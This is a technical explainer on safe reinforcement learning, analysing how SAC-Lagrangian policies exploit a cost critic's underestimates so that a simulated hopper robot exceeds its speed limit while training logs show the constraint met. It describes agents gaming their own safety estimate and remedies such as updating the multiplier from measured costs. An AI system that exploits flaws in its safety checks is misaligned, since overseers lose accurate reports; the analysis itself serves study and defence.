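# How policies exploit underestimated costs in safe reinforcement learning

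## Constrained reinforcement learning and the cost critic

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then returns a number, the reward, and moves to its next state. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. It is usually a neural network, and training adjusts its weights to increase total reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which the environment returns for unsafe behaviour. The agent must then maximize total reward while keeping cumulative cost below a limit.

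An engineer could instead fold safety into the reward by subtracting a penalty for every unsafe step, but the size of that penalty is hard to choose, whereas a limit on cost is much easier to specify. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*, keep the reward and safety signals separate because a single reward function forces its designer to fix the trade-off between safety and performance in advance.

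Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, train a simulated one-legged robot to hop fast while limiting how often it exceeds a speed threshold. At each step, the robot earns one point for staying upright, plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for motor effort. The step has a cost of 1 if the robot's speed exceeds 0.7402 and 0 otherwise. An episode (a single run from start to finish) lasts 1,000 steps unless the robot falls, which ends it early. The paper gives the episode cost limit as 5 in one place and 25 in another. They trace the limit of 25 to the earlier work behind the benchmark, and it lets the robot exceed the threshold on 2.5% of the steps in a full episode. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, train similar robots but use the speed itself as the cost,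 so cost figures from the two papers are not on the same scale.

### The limit and its price

The usual formal model is the constrained Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, a reward function r(s, a), a non-negative cost function c(s, a), a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a cost limit d. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The discount factor gives less weight to later rewards and costs. With γ = 0.99, a cost one hundred steps ahead counts for about 0.37 times as much as the same cost now.

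Two value functions summarise what follows from taking action a in state s and then following the policy:

Q_r(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Q_c(s, a) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …]

For the hopper, Q_c counts future speeding steps, with nearer steps weighted more heavily. A robot that never speeds has a Q_c of 0, and one that speeds on every step of an endless episode has a Q_c of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Nobody can compute these functions exactly for any but the simplest robots, so a network called the reward critic estimates Q_r and another called the cost critic estimates Q_c. A hat marks an estimate, as in Q̂_c.

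The agent's problem is to maximise the average of Q_r subject to the average of Q_c being at most d. (Because the limit applies to an average, single episodes may exceed it.) Most algorithms turn this into an objective without a constraint by attaching a weight λ, the Lagrange multiplier, to the cost:

min over λ ≥ 0, max over π, of E[Q_r(s, a) − λ(Q_c(s, a) − d)]

where π is the policy. The multiplier works as a price. Suppose the hopper could move at 1.5 rather than 0.74. It would gain about 0.76 in reward on each step and pay a cost of 1 on each step. At λ = 0.5 speeding is worth it, and at λ = 1 it is not. The engineer does not need to know the figure of 0.76, because training raises λ while the cost is above the limit and lowers it while the cost is below.

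These methods are called primal-dual because they alternate between updating the policy (primal) and updating the multiplier λ (dual). Liu, Cen and colleagues (2022) point out in *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that for any fixed policy, the optimal λ is infinite if the policy is over the limit and zero if it is under. Algorithms therefore move λ in small steps, and a poorly chosen step size can make training unstable.

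### One training step of SAC-Lagrangian

*Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja et al., 2018) describes soft actor-critic (SAC), which encourages the agent to explore by adding an entropy bonus to the reward, or extra credit for keeping the choice of action random. In 2020, Ha and colleagues added a cost critic and a multiplier to SAC, with a limit on cost at every time step. Yang and colleagues described a version with a limit on cumulative cost. One pass of this constrained algorithm, SAC-Lagrangian, goes as follows for the hopper.

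1. The robot acts. The program samples an action a from the current policy in state s, and the simulator returns the reward r, the cost c (0 or 1) and the next state s′.

2. The program stores the transition (s, a, r, c, s′) in the replay buffer, a large memory of past experience. When the buffer is full, the oldest transitions go first, as *Soft Actor-Critic with Beta Policy via Implicit Reparameterization Gradients* (2024) specifies. The program then draws a random batch of stored transitions, 256 of them in the experiments of Li and colleagues.

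3. The reward critics move toward a target. For each transition in the batch, the program samples a next action a′ from the current policy in s′ and computes r + γ[min(Q̂′_r1, Q̂′_r2) − β log π(a′|s′)]. The last term is the entropy bonus, with weight β. The primes mark slow-moving copies of the critics, known as target networks, which keep the target from jumping about. SAC trains two reward critics and takes the lower estimate because, as *SACn* (2025) explains, a single one tends to put the reward too high once the policy optimises against it.

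4. The cost critic moves toward its own target, c + γQ̂′_c(s′, a′). This is a bootstrapped target: part observation, part estimate. If the hopper was speeding on the stored step and the target network puts the later cost at 3, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 3 = 3.97. Only the 1 comes from the simulator.

5. The policy changes so as to lower β log π(a|s) − Q̂_r(s, a) + λQ̂_c(s, a), averaged over states from the batch and fresh actions from the current policy. The limit d is a constant and drops out. No observed cost enters this step, only the critic's output.

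6. The multiplier moves by λ ← max(0, λ + η(average Q̂_c − d)), where η is its learning rate. Li and colleagues start λ at 1 on the speed tasks and use a rate of 0.0003. If the estimate sat one full unit above the limit, plain gradient steps would need some 3,300 updates to bring λ from 1 to 2.

The program also moves the target networks slightly toward the current critics and, in most versions, adjusts β to keep the policy's randomness near a chosen level. Then the loop repeats. The order of updates varies, and Wu and colleagues update the policy before the critics. This should matter little over hundreds of thousands of passes, since each update uses the results of the previous pass.

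The entropy bonus is included in steps 3 and 5, which deal with reward, but not in step 4. If the cost critic's target included an entropy term, its estimate would combine entropy with a count of speeding steps and could not be meaningfully compared with d. Randomness still affects safety through the actions it produces. Yang and colleagues recommend setting a low minimum for the policy's entropy, or no minimum, in safety-critical work, because a policy that has finished exploring is less risky when it is close to deterministic.

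### Why practitioners reuse old data, and what it does to the critic

SAC-Lagrangian is off-policy, meaning it learns from experience that earlier versions of the policy gathered. On-policy methods such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) need new experience to evaluate each new policy. *Enhancing Hardware Fault Tolerance in Machines with Reinforcement Learning Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2024) says that SAC needs fewer interactions with the environment than PPO because it uses a replay buffer. Li and colleagues keep about a million transitions, equal to a thousand full hopper episodes. With batches of 256 and one update per environment step, a transition added to a full buffer is used in about 256 updates on average before it is discarded. The programmer can increase reuse by running more updates per environment step, a number that the training loop in the survey *Reinforcement Learning*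 (2024) leaves open.

Learning from fewer steps has a second benefit in safe reinforcement learning, because steps taken during training can themselves be unsafe. A real robot that learns in a tenth of the steps has far fewer chances to hurt someone during training. Liu and colleagues report that their off-policy algorithm reached the same reward as on-policy methods with 100 to 1,000 times less cumulative cost. They compared a new algorithm with older ones, so data reuse does not account for all of the difference, but a difference that large explains why off-policy methods are appealing.

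In the same experiments, however, the on-policy baselines kept to the cost limit better over the last 20% of training than the off-policy Lagrangian baselines, including SAC-Lagrangian. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that primal-dual methods are not easy to adapt to off-policy learning, because these methods depend heavily on an accurate estimate of the current policy's cost.

Stored transitions remain accurate records of what the simulator did after a given action, however much the policy has changed since, but they cover the current policy's behavior poorly. Early in training the hopper mostly topples or shuffles, so the buffer fills with slow states. Later the policy runs near the speed limit, and steps 4 and 5 evaluate the cost critic at fast actions that few stored transitions resemble. The network extrapolates there, with little observed cost to correct it. Wu and colleagues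 attribute the larger value errors of off-policy methods to this mismatch between the stored data and the current policy, known as distribution shift.

Step 6 has a second mismatch. The constraint applies to the states that the current policy visits, but the program averages Q̂_c over states from the buffer, many of which the current policy would no longer reach. Even a perfect critic would therefore give a somewhat wrong average. On-policy methods avoid this problem because they can adjust λ using the costs of the episodes they have just run.

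### From an episode limit to a limit on the critic's scale

People state cost limits per episode and without discounting: at most 25 speeding steps in a run of 1,000. The cost critic estimates a discounted sum, which is a much smaller number. Liu and colleagues convert one into the other with a formula that Li and colleagues restate and apply to every off-policy method they test:

d = d_episode(1 − γ^T) / (T(1 − γ))

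Here T is the episode length. If the robot incurs cost at an even rate and just reaches the episode limit, it incurs d_episode/T per step, and the discounted sum of that constant over T steps is the expression above. For the hopper, γ^T is 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004, so the numerator is almost exactly 25. The denominator is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10, so the limit on the critic's scale is about 2.5. An episode limit of 5 would give 0.5.

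An audit of such an agent should first check the threshold for Q̂_c. A programmer who forgets the conversion and compares Q̂_c with 25 allows the hopper to exceed its speed limit on a quarter of its steps, about 250 per episode, and the training code will not raise an error.

The formula assumes that cost arrives evenly over the episode, which Liu and colleagues describe as an equal probability of violation at every time step. A hopper with a steady gait comes fairly close to this. If it instead exceeds the speed limit on its first 25 steps and never again, its episode cost exactly equals the episode limit. Its discounted cost from the first state is about 22, nearly nine times the converted limit. But the average over all states in the episode, most of which have no cost ahead of them, is only about 0.3, so step 6 would lower λ even though any further violation would exceed the episode limit.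 Both numbers come from a critic without any error. The formula also treats T as fixed, while a hopper that falls ends its episode early. A gap between the episode cost and the episode limit can therefore come from the conversion alone, and an auditor has to rule that out before blaming the critic.

### The limit binds the estimate

A harder problem remains even when the conversion is right. Steps 5 and 6 use Q̂_c, and nothing in the loop compares the true Q_c with d. Suppose the hopper's critic settles at an average of 2.4 while the true average is 5. Because the estimate is below the limit of 2.5, λ drifts down and the penalty for speeding shrinks, although the robot already speeds on about 50 steps per episode, twice what the limit allows. If the critic overestimated and underestimated equally, its errors might largely cancel in the average, but step 5 steers the policy toward actions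 with a low Q̂_c, and some of those estimates are low only because the critic is wrong. The robot's safety depends on the true cost, but the algorithm enforces the limit on the estimate, so a training log that plots only Q̂_c against d will show the constraint as satisfied even while the robot violates it.

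## Why the policy picks actions whose cost is underestimated

A cost critic's estimates can be right on average across the actions available in a state but too low for the action the policy takes. Suppose the hopper can push off in ten slightly different ways, all with the same true cost. The critic overestimates the cost of some and underestimates the cost of others. A policy trained to reduce cost settles on a push-off whose cost is underestimated, and steps 5 and 6 of the training loop then use that low estimate. Auctions have a similar problem, called the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder is usually someone who overvalued the item.

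Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the effect for Q-learning, which has no separate policy network. Q-learning trains the value of each action toward the observed reward plus the discounted value of the action with the highest estimate in the next state. A neural network gets each value slightly wrong, and Thrun and Schwartz modelled these errors as independent and uniformly distributed between −w and w, so they average zero. But the maximum is too high on average, because the largest estimate tends to have a positive error. For n actions of equal true value, the average excess is w(n − 1)/(n + 1), which is a third of w for two actions and two thirds of w for five. As van Hasselt explains in *Double Q-learning* (2010), the algorithm treats the largest estimate as if it were the largest expected value.

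The bias is greatest when all the actions are equally good, and it disappears when the best action is so much better than the others that no error could change the ranking. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected little bias in board games, where few moves are good, and a lot in navigation, where many movements lead to about equally good places. The hopper is more like navigation, since a slightly different torque at one joint barely changes what follows.

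### The inequality for cost

The agent wants cost to be low, so the direction reverses. Write ε for the critic's error at an action, with an average of zero at every action. Then

E[min(Q_c + ε)] ≤ min Q_c

where both minima run over the actions in one state. The proof is short. Let a* be the action with the lowest true cost. The lowest estimate cannot exceed the estimate at a*, and the estimate at a* averages its true cost, because its error averages zero. So the lowest estimate averages at most the true minimum.

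This proof does not require independent errors, but the size of the bias depends heavily on how the errors are related. If the critic is wrong by the same amount at every action, it still ranks the actions correctly, and selection adds no bias. Thrun and Schwartz note that the errors of real function approximators are generally not independent, and that the effect of this dependence is hard to quantify.

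The inequality compares the lowest estimated cost with the lowest true cost. An auditor instead needs to compare the estimated and true costs of the chosen action. That gap is at least as wide, because the chosen action's true cost cannot be below the minimum.

Wu and colleagues use this inequality to explain cost underestimation in off-policy Lagrangian agents. They argue that the policy update minimises the estimated cost whenever λ is above zero, but this is a simplification, because the update lowers λQ̂_c − Q̂_r. Errors in the reward critic therefore also influence which action the policy picks, and they dominate when λ is small.

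### How the multiplier changes the selection

A simple model shows how much cost errors affect which action the policy picks. Suppose n actions have the same true reward value and the same true cost, and let e_r and e_c be the errors of the reward critic and the cost critic at each action. The errors are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviations σ_r and σ_c, and they are independent of each other and across actions. Because the true values are equal, the choice depends only on the errors, and the policy takes the action with the highest score S = e_r − λe_c.

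1. The variance of a score is σ_r² + λ²σ_c².

2. The highest of n scores averages m_n√(σ_r² + λ²σ_c²), where m_n is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

3. For an action with a known score S, the cost error averages −λσ_c²S/(σ_r² + λ²σ_c²). This is the ordinary regression of one normal variable on another.

4. Putting the average highest score in place of S gives the expected cost error at the chosen action:

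−λσ_c²m_n/√(σ_r² + λ²σ_c²)

The same steps give an average reward error of σ_r²m_n/√(σ_r² + λ²σ_c²) at the same action. The table illustrates both formulas for ten actions, with both standard deviations set to 1. Its values are calculated from the formulas rather than measured from a trained agent.

| λ | Average cost error at the chosen action | Average reward error at the chosen action |
|---|---|---|
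| 0.1 | −0.15 | +1.53 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | +1.38 |
| 1 | −1.09 | +1.09 |
| 2 | −1.38 | +0.69 |
| 10 | −1.53 | +0.15 |

A larger multiplier λ makes the policy's choice of action depend more on errors in the estimated cost. At λ = 0.1, the policy mostly chooses actions whose reward the critic overestimates. At λ = 10, it almost always chooses the action whose cost the critic underestimates most, and the bias can hardly grow further because it levels off at −σ_c·m_n. The hopper's cost limit is about 2.5 on the critic's scale, so an error of −1.09 would underestimate the cost by more than two fifths of the limit.

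The formula also implies that a more accurate reward critic makes the cost bias worse. Halving σ_r to 0.5 at λ = 1 moves the cost error from −1.09 to −1.38, because when the reward estimates are less noisy, cost errors have more influence on which action the policy picks.

A larger λ also steers the policy toward actions with lower true cost, so underestimation does not imply that raising λ makes the agent less safe. Suppose true costs vary between actions with a standard deviation of τ, again with normal distributions and equal true rewards. Then a fraction τ²/(τ² + σ_c²) of the apparent reduction in cost is real, and the rest is error. With τ and σ_c both equal to 1, half of the reduction is real at every λ. At λ = 10, the chosen action's true cost is about 1.09 below average, while the critic's estimate is about 2.17 below. The real fraction probably shrinks during training, because the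 policy exploits the large, real differences early and is left choosing among actions of nearly equal merit.

The bias depends a good deal on two assumptions, that errors are independent across actions and that reward errors are independent of cost errors. Neighbouring actions pass through the same network, so their errors will tend to be similar. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9 between actions, for both critics, the bias at λ = 1 shrinks from −1.09 to −0.34. Reward and cost errors may also be correlated. For example, if both critics overestimate for fast hopping, an action chosen for its overestimated reward would often have an overestimated cost too. With a correlation of 0.5 between reward and cost errors, the cost error is −0.77 at λ = 1 but about +0.65 at λ = 0.1, where the critic would overestimate the chosen action's cost. A Lagrangian agent therefore may not underestimate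 cost throughout training. The pressure toward underestimation dominates once λ is large enough for cost to drive the choice of action.

### How an unsafe action passes as a safe one

Underestimation matters most for safety when a high-reward action truly breaks the limit, a case the equal-cost example leaves out. As an illustration, ten fast push-offs each have a true cost of 3.5 against a limit of 2.5, and the critic's errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1. A push-off looks safe if its error is below −1, which has a probability of about 0.16. The probability that at least one of the ten looks safe is 1 − 0.84¹⁰, or about 0.82. So although the critic classifies each push-off correctly 84% of the time, the policy can find an unsafe one that looks safe in about four out of five such states.

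Overestimating costs affects the policy's choice far less. If the hopper also has ten slow push-offs, each with a true cost of 1.5, the critic wrongly puts each one over the limit with the same probability of 0.16. But the hopper needs only one that looks safe, and the chance that all ten look unsafe is about one in a hundred million.

To adapt the example to SAC-Lagrangian, which does not test single actions against the limit, suppose a slow push-off costs 1.5, the fast ones bring 1 more in reward value, and λ is 1. The policy then prefers a fast push-off whenever its estimated cost is below 2.5, so the earlier arithmetic still applies. The lowest of the ten estimates averages 3.5 − 1.54, or 1.96. If every state looked like this one and the policy always took the push-off with the lowest estimate, the cost in the training log would be about 2, well under the limit. The hopper would actually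 speed on about 35 steps per episode, although only 25 are permitted.

With more candidates, at least one unsafe action is more likely to look safe. If every push-off had a true cost of 4.5, two standard deviations over the limit, each would look safe with a probability of 0.023, but at least one of ten would look safe about 21% of the time. A robot with continuous joint torques has infinitely many actions. Their shared errors reduce the effective number of candidates, though nobody can determine that number from the network.

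*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes the same failure. The agent wrongly rates high-reward actions that violate the constraint as safe and takes them, and later value updates propagate the error.

### How the error spreads through the targets

The cost critic learns from bootstrapped targets, so an estimate that is too low in one state lowers the targets for the states before it. If the hopper's critic underestimates the cost of a fast landing, it will soon underestimate the cost of the jump that leads to the landing, and then the cost of the run-up to the jump.

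Suppose the estimate at the next step picks up an additional offset b every time the program builds a target from it. After one backup the error is γb. After two it is γb + γ²b, and after many it approaches

γb/(1 − γ)

The appendix of Thrun and Schwartz contains this sum for a chain of states leading to a goal. With γ = 0.99, the final error is 99 times the offset. An offset of −0.05 is small compared with a limit of 2.5, but the resulting error would reach −0.47 after 10 backups, −3.1 after 100, and eventually almost −5.

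Thrun and Schwartz also tested a simulated robot that had to reach a goal around an obstacle, with five possible movements and a reward of 1 at the goal. They varied the discount factor from 0.1 to 0.98. The best of the six approximators they tried, which was based on stored examples, failed completely at 0.98. One of the neural networks learned values that often exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although no true value could exceed 1. A high discount factor also makes learning harder in other ways, so the experiment does not isolate the selection effect. But values ten times the possible maximum are hard to explain unless errors accumulate.

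Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, reach a similar result without assuming a constant offset. A network never fits its targets exactly, and each update leaves some residual δ between the target and the estimate. Unrolling the targets step by step shows that the critic learns the discounted sum of future rewards minus the discounted sum of future residuals. The same algebra holds for cost:

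Q̂_c(s, a) = E[(c₀ − δ₀) + γ(c₁ − δ₁) + γ²(c₂ − δ₂) + …]

Residuals whose average along the policy's path isn't zero can accumulate to as much as 100 times that average at γ = 0.99, while those that average zero add only noise. Fujimoto and colleagues add that each gradient step reduces the error only on its batch, with no guarantee about the rest of the state space.

Cost critics do not usually drift as far as γb/(1 − γ), because the offset does not stay constant. The program keeps refitting the critic, and the policy keeps collecting new data on the actions it favours. When the hopper tries a fast push-off whose cost the critic underestimates, the simulator returns a cost of 1 and the buffer stores it. This correction takes time. With a buffer of a million transitions and batches of 256, the program first draws a new transition after about 3,900 updates on average, though the policy will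 have added many similar ones by then. The observation also corrects only the immediate cost, and the rest of the target is still an estimate.

Cost cannot be negative, so if the programmer clips the critic's output at zero, the estimate can also be too low by at most the true cost. For a hopper with a true average cost of 5, the estimate can be at most 5 too low. Clipping doesn't ensure that the policy meets the constraint, because an estimate of zero satisfies any cost limit. A critic with a linear output and no clipping can return negative costs, so an auditor should check which kind the code uses.

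### The missing minimum in soft actor-critic

In SAC-Lagrangian, any selection of underestimated costs must come from step 5, which shifts the policy toward actions with low estimated cost. Step 4 then samples the next action from the shifted policy. The argument from Q-learning doesn't carry over directly, because Q-learning has a maximum in its target and step 4 contains no minimum. If the policy never changed, there would be no selection, and zero-mean errors would remain zero-mean however far they spread. Gao and colleagues introduce the bias with a Q-learning update that has an explicit minimum over next actions, but the standard cost update they later modify has no such minimum.

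Fujimoto and colleagues ran an experiment that separates the effect of bootstrapping from the effect of optimising a policy against the critic. They trained a reward critic on a hopper task without safety costs, once with a fixed policy and once with a policy that kept learning from the critic, and varied how fast the target network followed the current one. When the policy was fixed, the estimates settled at similar values regardless of that speed. They diverged wildly when the policy was learning and the target network moved fast, so bootstrapping alone did not cause the divergence.

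They also give a proof that a single policy update can create the bias. It concerns a deterministic policy, which outputs one action per state, and it compares two small updates from the same starting point. One follows the slope of the critic Q̂ and leads to the policy π_approx. The other follows the slope of the true value Q, which no program knows, and leads to π_true. For reward, the argument is a chain of three inequalities:

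E[Q̂(s, π_approx(s))] ≥ E[Q̂(s, π_true(s))] ≥ E[Q(s, π_true(s))] ≥ E[Q(s, π_approx(s))]

The left inequality holds because π_approx is the result of the best small step according to the critic. The right one holds because π_true is the result of the best small step according to the true value. The middle one holds if we assume that the critic's estimate at π_true is not too low on average. Together, the inequalities imply that the critic overestimates the value of π_approx, the policy it was just used to produce.

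Besides a deterministic policy, the proof requires that the step is small enough, that both gradients are rescaled to the same length, and that the middle inequality holds. Fujimoto and colleagues show that the result also holds without rescaling if the critic is exactly right on average for every policy on the way from the old one toward π_true, which is a stronger assumption. They concede that the bias from a single update may be minimal, but worry that it builds up over many updates, as a poor critic rates poor actions highly and the next policy update reinforces them.

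Gao and colleagues reverse the chain of inequalities for cost. They assume that when the agent is over its limit, the policy update lowers the estimated cost. If the critic does not overestimate cost on average at the policy that the true cost would have produced, then it underestimates cost, or is at best exactly right, at the policy that the estimated cost produced. This argument is sound within its scope, but it does not fully cover a Lagrangian agent, because the update it describes minimises cost alone, which corresponds to a very large λ. At a moderate λ, the chain applies to the combined objective Q̂_r − λQ̂_c and shows that the critics overestimate it. It does not show how much of the error is in the reward and how much is in the cost, which the formula with m_n works out for its simplified case. The middle inequality also assumes part of the conclusion, since a critic that starts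 out too high can stay too high.

A short calculation avoids that starting condition. Hold both critics fixed and let step 5 move the policy's action by a small amount η along the slope of Q̂_r − λQ̂_c. The cost error at the action changes by η times the slope of the error times the slope of the objective. The objective's slope itself contains −λ times the slope of the cost error, so the product contains −λ times a square. If the slopes of the errors average zero and are unrelated to the true slopes and to each other, all the other terms cancel on average, leaving

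average change in cost error = −ηλ × average squared slope of the cost error

This is negative for any λ above zero, whether the critic was too high or too low beforehand. The policy can exploit errors that vary from one action to the next, even if the critic is right on average. If the critic is too low by 2 at every action, the error slope is zero, so the policy can't exploit the error.

SAC's policy is random, which weakens the effect. For fixed critics, step 5 moves the policy toward choosing each action with probability proportional to exp((Q̂_r − λQ̂_c)/β), where β is the weight on the entropy bonus. When β is large, the expected cost error over n actions is about −λσ_c²(1 − 1/n)/β. For the ten actions in the table, with λ = 1 and β = 5, that gives −0.18 instead of −1.09. As β falls, the policy concentrates on the top-scoring action and the bias returns to its full size. The low entropy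 that Yang and colleagues recommend for safety-critical work therefore increases the bias, because the policy relies on the few actions whose errors make them look best.

The target network offers little protection against this bias. Step 4 could avoid the bias if the network evaluating the next action had errors unrelated to those the policy exploited, but the target network trails the current critic and shares most of its errors. Fujimoto and colleagues tested this for reward with a variant that, like SAC, chose actions with the current policy and valued them with the target network. It overestimated about as much as the unmodified algorithm, which they attributed to how slowly the policy and the networks change.

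The evidence for the mechanism is stronger for reward than for cost. Researchers have measured underestimated costs in several trained agents, including SAC-Lagrangian, but these measurements do not show what caused the underestimation. The adapted proof does not closely describe the agents that Gao and colleagues tested. Those agents are on-policy, and their cost critic estimates the cost of states, not of actions. Their policy updates use cost estimates computed along sampled trajectories and never follow a critic's gradient with respect to the action. A policy can still favour actions whose sampled cost happened to be low, but the proof would need reworking to cover that case.

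### Too few costly events

A critic can underestimate cost even when the policy doesn't select actions for their low estimates. When unsafe events are rare, most batches contain few or none of them. If one stored transition in a thousand carries a cost, a batch of 256 has none that do about 77% of the time. A new network typically starts with outputs near zero and has to learn every positive cost from those few examples. Until it does, it underestimates the cost of every action in dangerous states.

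Wu and colleagues ran into this with a critic designed to overestimate cost, which adds a multiple of the disagreement between several networks to their average estimate. It overestimated cost early in training on the hopper, but not on PointButton2, where a simulated robot must reach and press buttons while avoiding hazards. They attribute the failure to that task's sparse costs, which make the values harder to learn. They give this explanation only in a footnote and did not test it separately, but it is plausible. If all the networks have learned too little about the hazards, they will give similarly low estimates, and their disagreement will add almost nothing.

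Gao and colleagues give a lemma on how slowly such a gap can close. In a simple table of values with learning rate α, each update of an entry multiplies its error by (1 − α), provided the targets are accurate. With α = 0.1, an estimate that starts 5 too low is still 1.7 too low after ten updates. A dangerous state that the agent rarely visits may not get ten updates for a long time. Gao and colleagues also point to forgetting. Once a policy has learned to avoid a hazard, it stops collecting new data there, so the network's estimate can drift and a later policy may return to the hazard.

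Selection and underfitting produce different errors in the cost estimate. Selection makes the estimate lower, relative to the true cost, at the policy's chosen action than at other actions in the same state. This effect weakens as λ approaches zero, at least when reward and cost errors are unrelated. An undertrained critic underestimates cost at chosen and unchosen actions alike, whatever the value of λ, and improves as costly events accumulate. Li and colleagues attribute the poor safety of off-policy Lagrangian methods to underestimation bias, a term that can cover both causes.

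In practice, the critic's undertraining and the policy's selection of underestimated actions reinforce each other. Suppose each of ten actions carries a 1% chance of a cost of 1, and the buffer holds 50 trials of each. Each action has a probability of about 0.6 of having no recorded cost, and it is nearly certain that at least one of the ten has none. The averages of the stored costs are unbiased, because overestimates for the actions with a recorded cost offset underestimates for the others. But the policy can choose an action with no recorded cost, which the critic estimates to be free of cost. Adding more costly examples to each batch would help an undertrained critic learn faster, but it would reduce the selection effect only to the extent that it made the errors more equal across actions.

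## How cost underestimation differs from reward overestimation

Optimising a policy against noisy estimates causes both cost underestimation and reward overestimation, which are errors of opposite sign. If a cost of 1 counts as a reward of −1, underestimating the cost means overestimating this reward.

Cost underestimation differs from reward overestimation because safe reinforcement learning sets a limit on cost but not on reward. An error that is harmless in a reward critic can therefore lead the policy to violate the constraint when it occurs in a cost critic.

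### Level and order

Wu and colleagues argue that a reward critic can be very inaccurate and still useful, as long as it ranks the actions correctly. If the hopper's reward critic rates every push-off 50 too high, the best push-off still has the highest estimate. Cost estimates need to be more accurate because the multiplier update compares them with an absolute threshold. If the hopper's true cost is 2.6, just over its limit of 2.5, but the critic estimates 2.4, the program lowers λ when it should raise it.

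Wu and colleagues add that even a slight error can produce a completely wrong λ, but this overstates the danger for an algorithm that moves λ in small steps. At a learning rate of 0.0003, each update in the example lowers λ by 0.00003 when it should raise it by the same amount. The error does significant damage only if it persists, and the damage is then roughly proportional to the size of the error.

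For a reward critic, the size of the differences between actions also matters, not just their order, because SAC's policy is random and weighs reward against cost. A critic that halves every difference in reward keeps the order but gives reward half its proper weight. The multiplier can make up for most of this by settling at about half its usual value.

The policy cannot exploit an error that is the same at every action, because such an error has no slope. To see what it does to the multiplier, split the cost critic's error into a constant b and a part ε that depends on the state and action:

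Q̂_c(s, a) = Q_c(s, a) + b + ε(s, a)

The constant b distorts only the multiplier, by shifting the average that step 6 compares with d. The action-dependent part ε distorts the policy directly by drawing it toward actions where ε is low. It then also distorts the multiplier, because step 6 averages the estimates at those actions.

An offset that varies between states can turn into an error that depends on the action. Suppose the critic underestimates the cost by 2 when the hopper is in the air but is correct when it is on the ground. The target for a push-off includes 0.99 times the cost estimate at the next state, so the target is 1.98 too low if the push-off lifts the hopper into the air and correct if the foot stays on the ground. After fitting these targets, the critic underestimates the cost of jumping.

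### Where training settles

When the multiplier λ is updated from the critic's estimates and is above zero, it stops moving only where the average estimate equals d. The true cost is then d minus the bias. With d = 2.5 and a bias of −1, training settles at a true cost of 3.5. The conversion from the first section multiplies this by 10, so the hopper speeds on about 35 steps per episode against a limit of 25. Because λ is steady in the training log, training appears to have converged successfully.

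The table applies the same arithmetic to other biases and to the stricter episode limit of 5, for which d is 0.5.

| Bias of the cost critic | True episode cost, limit 25 | True episode cost, limit 5 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 45 | 25 |
| −1 | 35 | 15 |
| −0.2 | 27 | 7 |
| 0 | 25 | 5 |
| +0.2 | 23 | 3 |
| +1 | 15 | no balance point |

A bias of −1 puts the hopper's true cost at 1.4 times the looser limit but three times the stricter one, so tightening the limit for safety makes the same bias matter more. In the bottom right cell, the estimated cost is 1 even for a hopper that never speeds, so it can never fall to the limit of 0.5. λ therefore rises indefinitely, and the cost term comes to dominate the reward term in the policy update.

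An engineer could offset a known, constant bias by lowering d by the same amount. In a trained agent, however, the bias changes with λ and the policy, so a correction that works at one point in training may fail at another.

The program can instead update λ from the measured costs of recent episodes:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d_episode))

where J_c is the mean episode cost. λ now settles only where the robot really speeds on 25 steps per episode, whatever the critic estimates. The constant b no longer affects anything, because the policy update ignores it and the multiplier update no longer uses the critic. The conversion to the critic's scale and the averaging over old states in the buffer also drop out of the multiplier update. In exchange, λ gets its information later. The critic gives an estimate at every update, whereas a full hopper episode takes 1,000 steps, and the average of a few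 episodes can be noisy.

Updating λ from measured costs does not remove the critic's action-dependent error, which can make the agent give up reward to meet the limit. For example, a slow push-off might have a true cost of 1.5, while a fast one has a true cost of 3.5 and earns 1 more in reward value. With a correct critic, the policy switches to the slow push-off once λ exceeds 1/(3.5 − 1.5), or 0.5. If the critic estimates the fast one's cost at 2.0, λ has to exceed 1/(2.0 − 1.5), or 2. λ does rise that far, because the measured cost stays above the limit until the policy switches. But λ applies in every state, so where the critic is correct, the agent now rejects actions that add 1.5 in reward for 1 in cost, which it would accept at λ = 0.5.

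A larger error can make the multiplier ineffective. If the critic estimates the cost of the fast push-off at 1.4, just below the slow one, the fast push-off leads by 1 + 0.1λ, so raising λ widens the unsafe action's lead. The measured cost stays at 35, so λ keeps rising, but the policy doesn't change until the critic learns from the new data. Adjusting λ from measured costs therefore enforces the constraint only if the critic ranks the safe action as safer.

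### The multiplier and the critics in OmniSafe and FSRL

OmniSafe and FSRL, two open-source libraries of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, update λ from a training statistic rather than from the critic. They differ in how many cost networks they use.

In the SAC-Lagrangian code of OmniSafe (2023), the policy update takes the minimum of two reward estimates but uses only one cost estimate. It then divides the whole policy loss by 1 + λ. This limits the size of the update as λ grows without changing the balance between reward and cost.

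After a set number of warm-up epochs, the code reads the mean episode cost from the training log and passes it to the multiplier. According to OmniSafe's documentation page *Lagrange Multiplier*, the new λ is the old λ plus a learning rate times the mean episode cost minus the cost limit, with the subtraction done first. Because the limit applies directly to the episode cost, a programmer using this code should enter 25 for the hopper, not 2.5.

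The SAC-Lagrangian agent in FSRL uses the same class, DoubleCritic, to build two networks for the reward and two for each cost. The class's prediction method returns the minimum of the two estimates, along with both individual estimates, which a comment describes as being for the bootstrapped target. The method has no separate option for cost.

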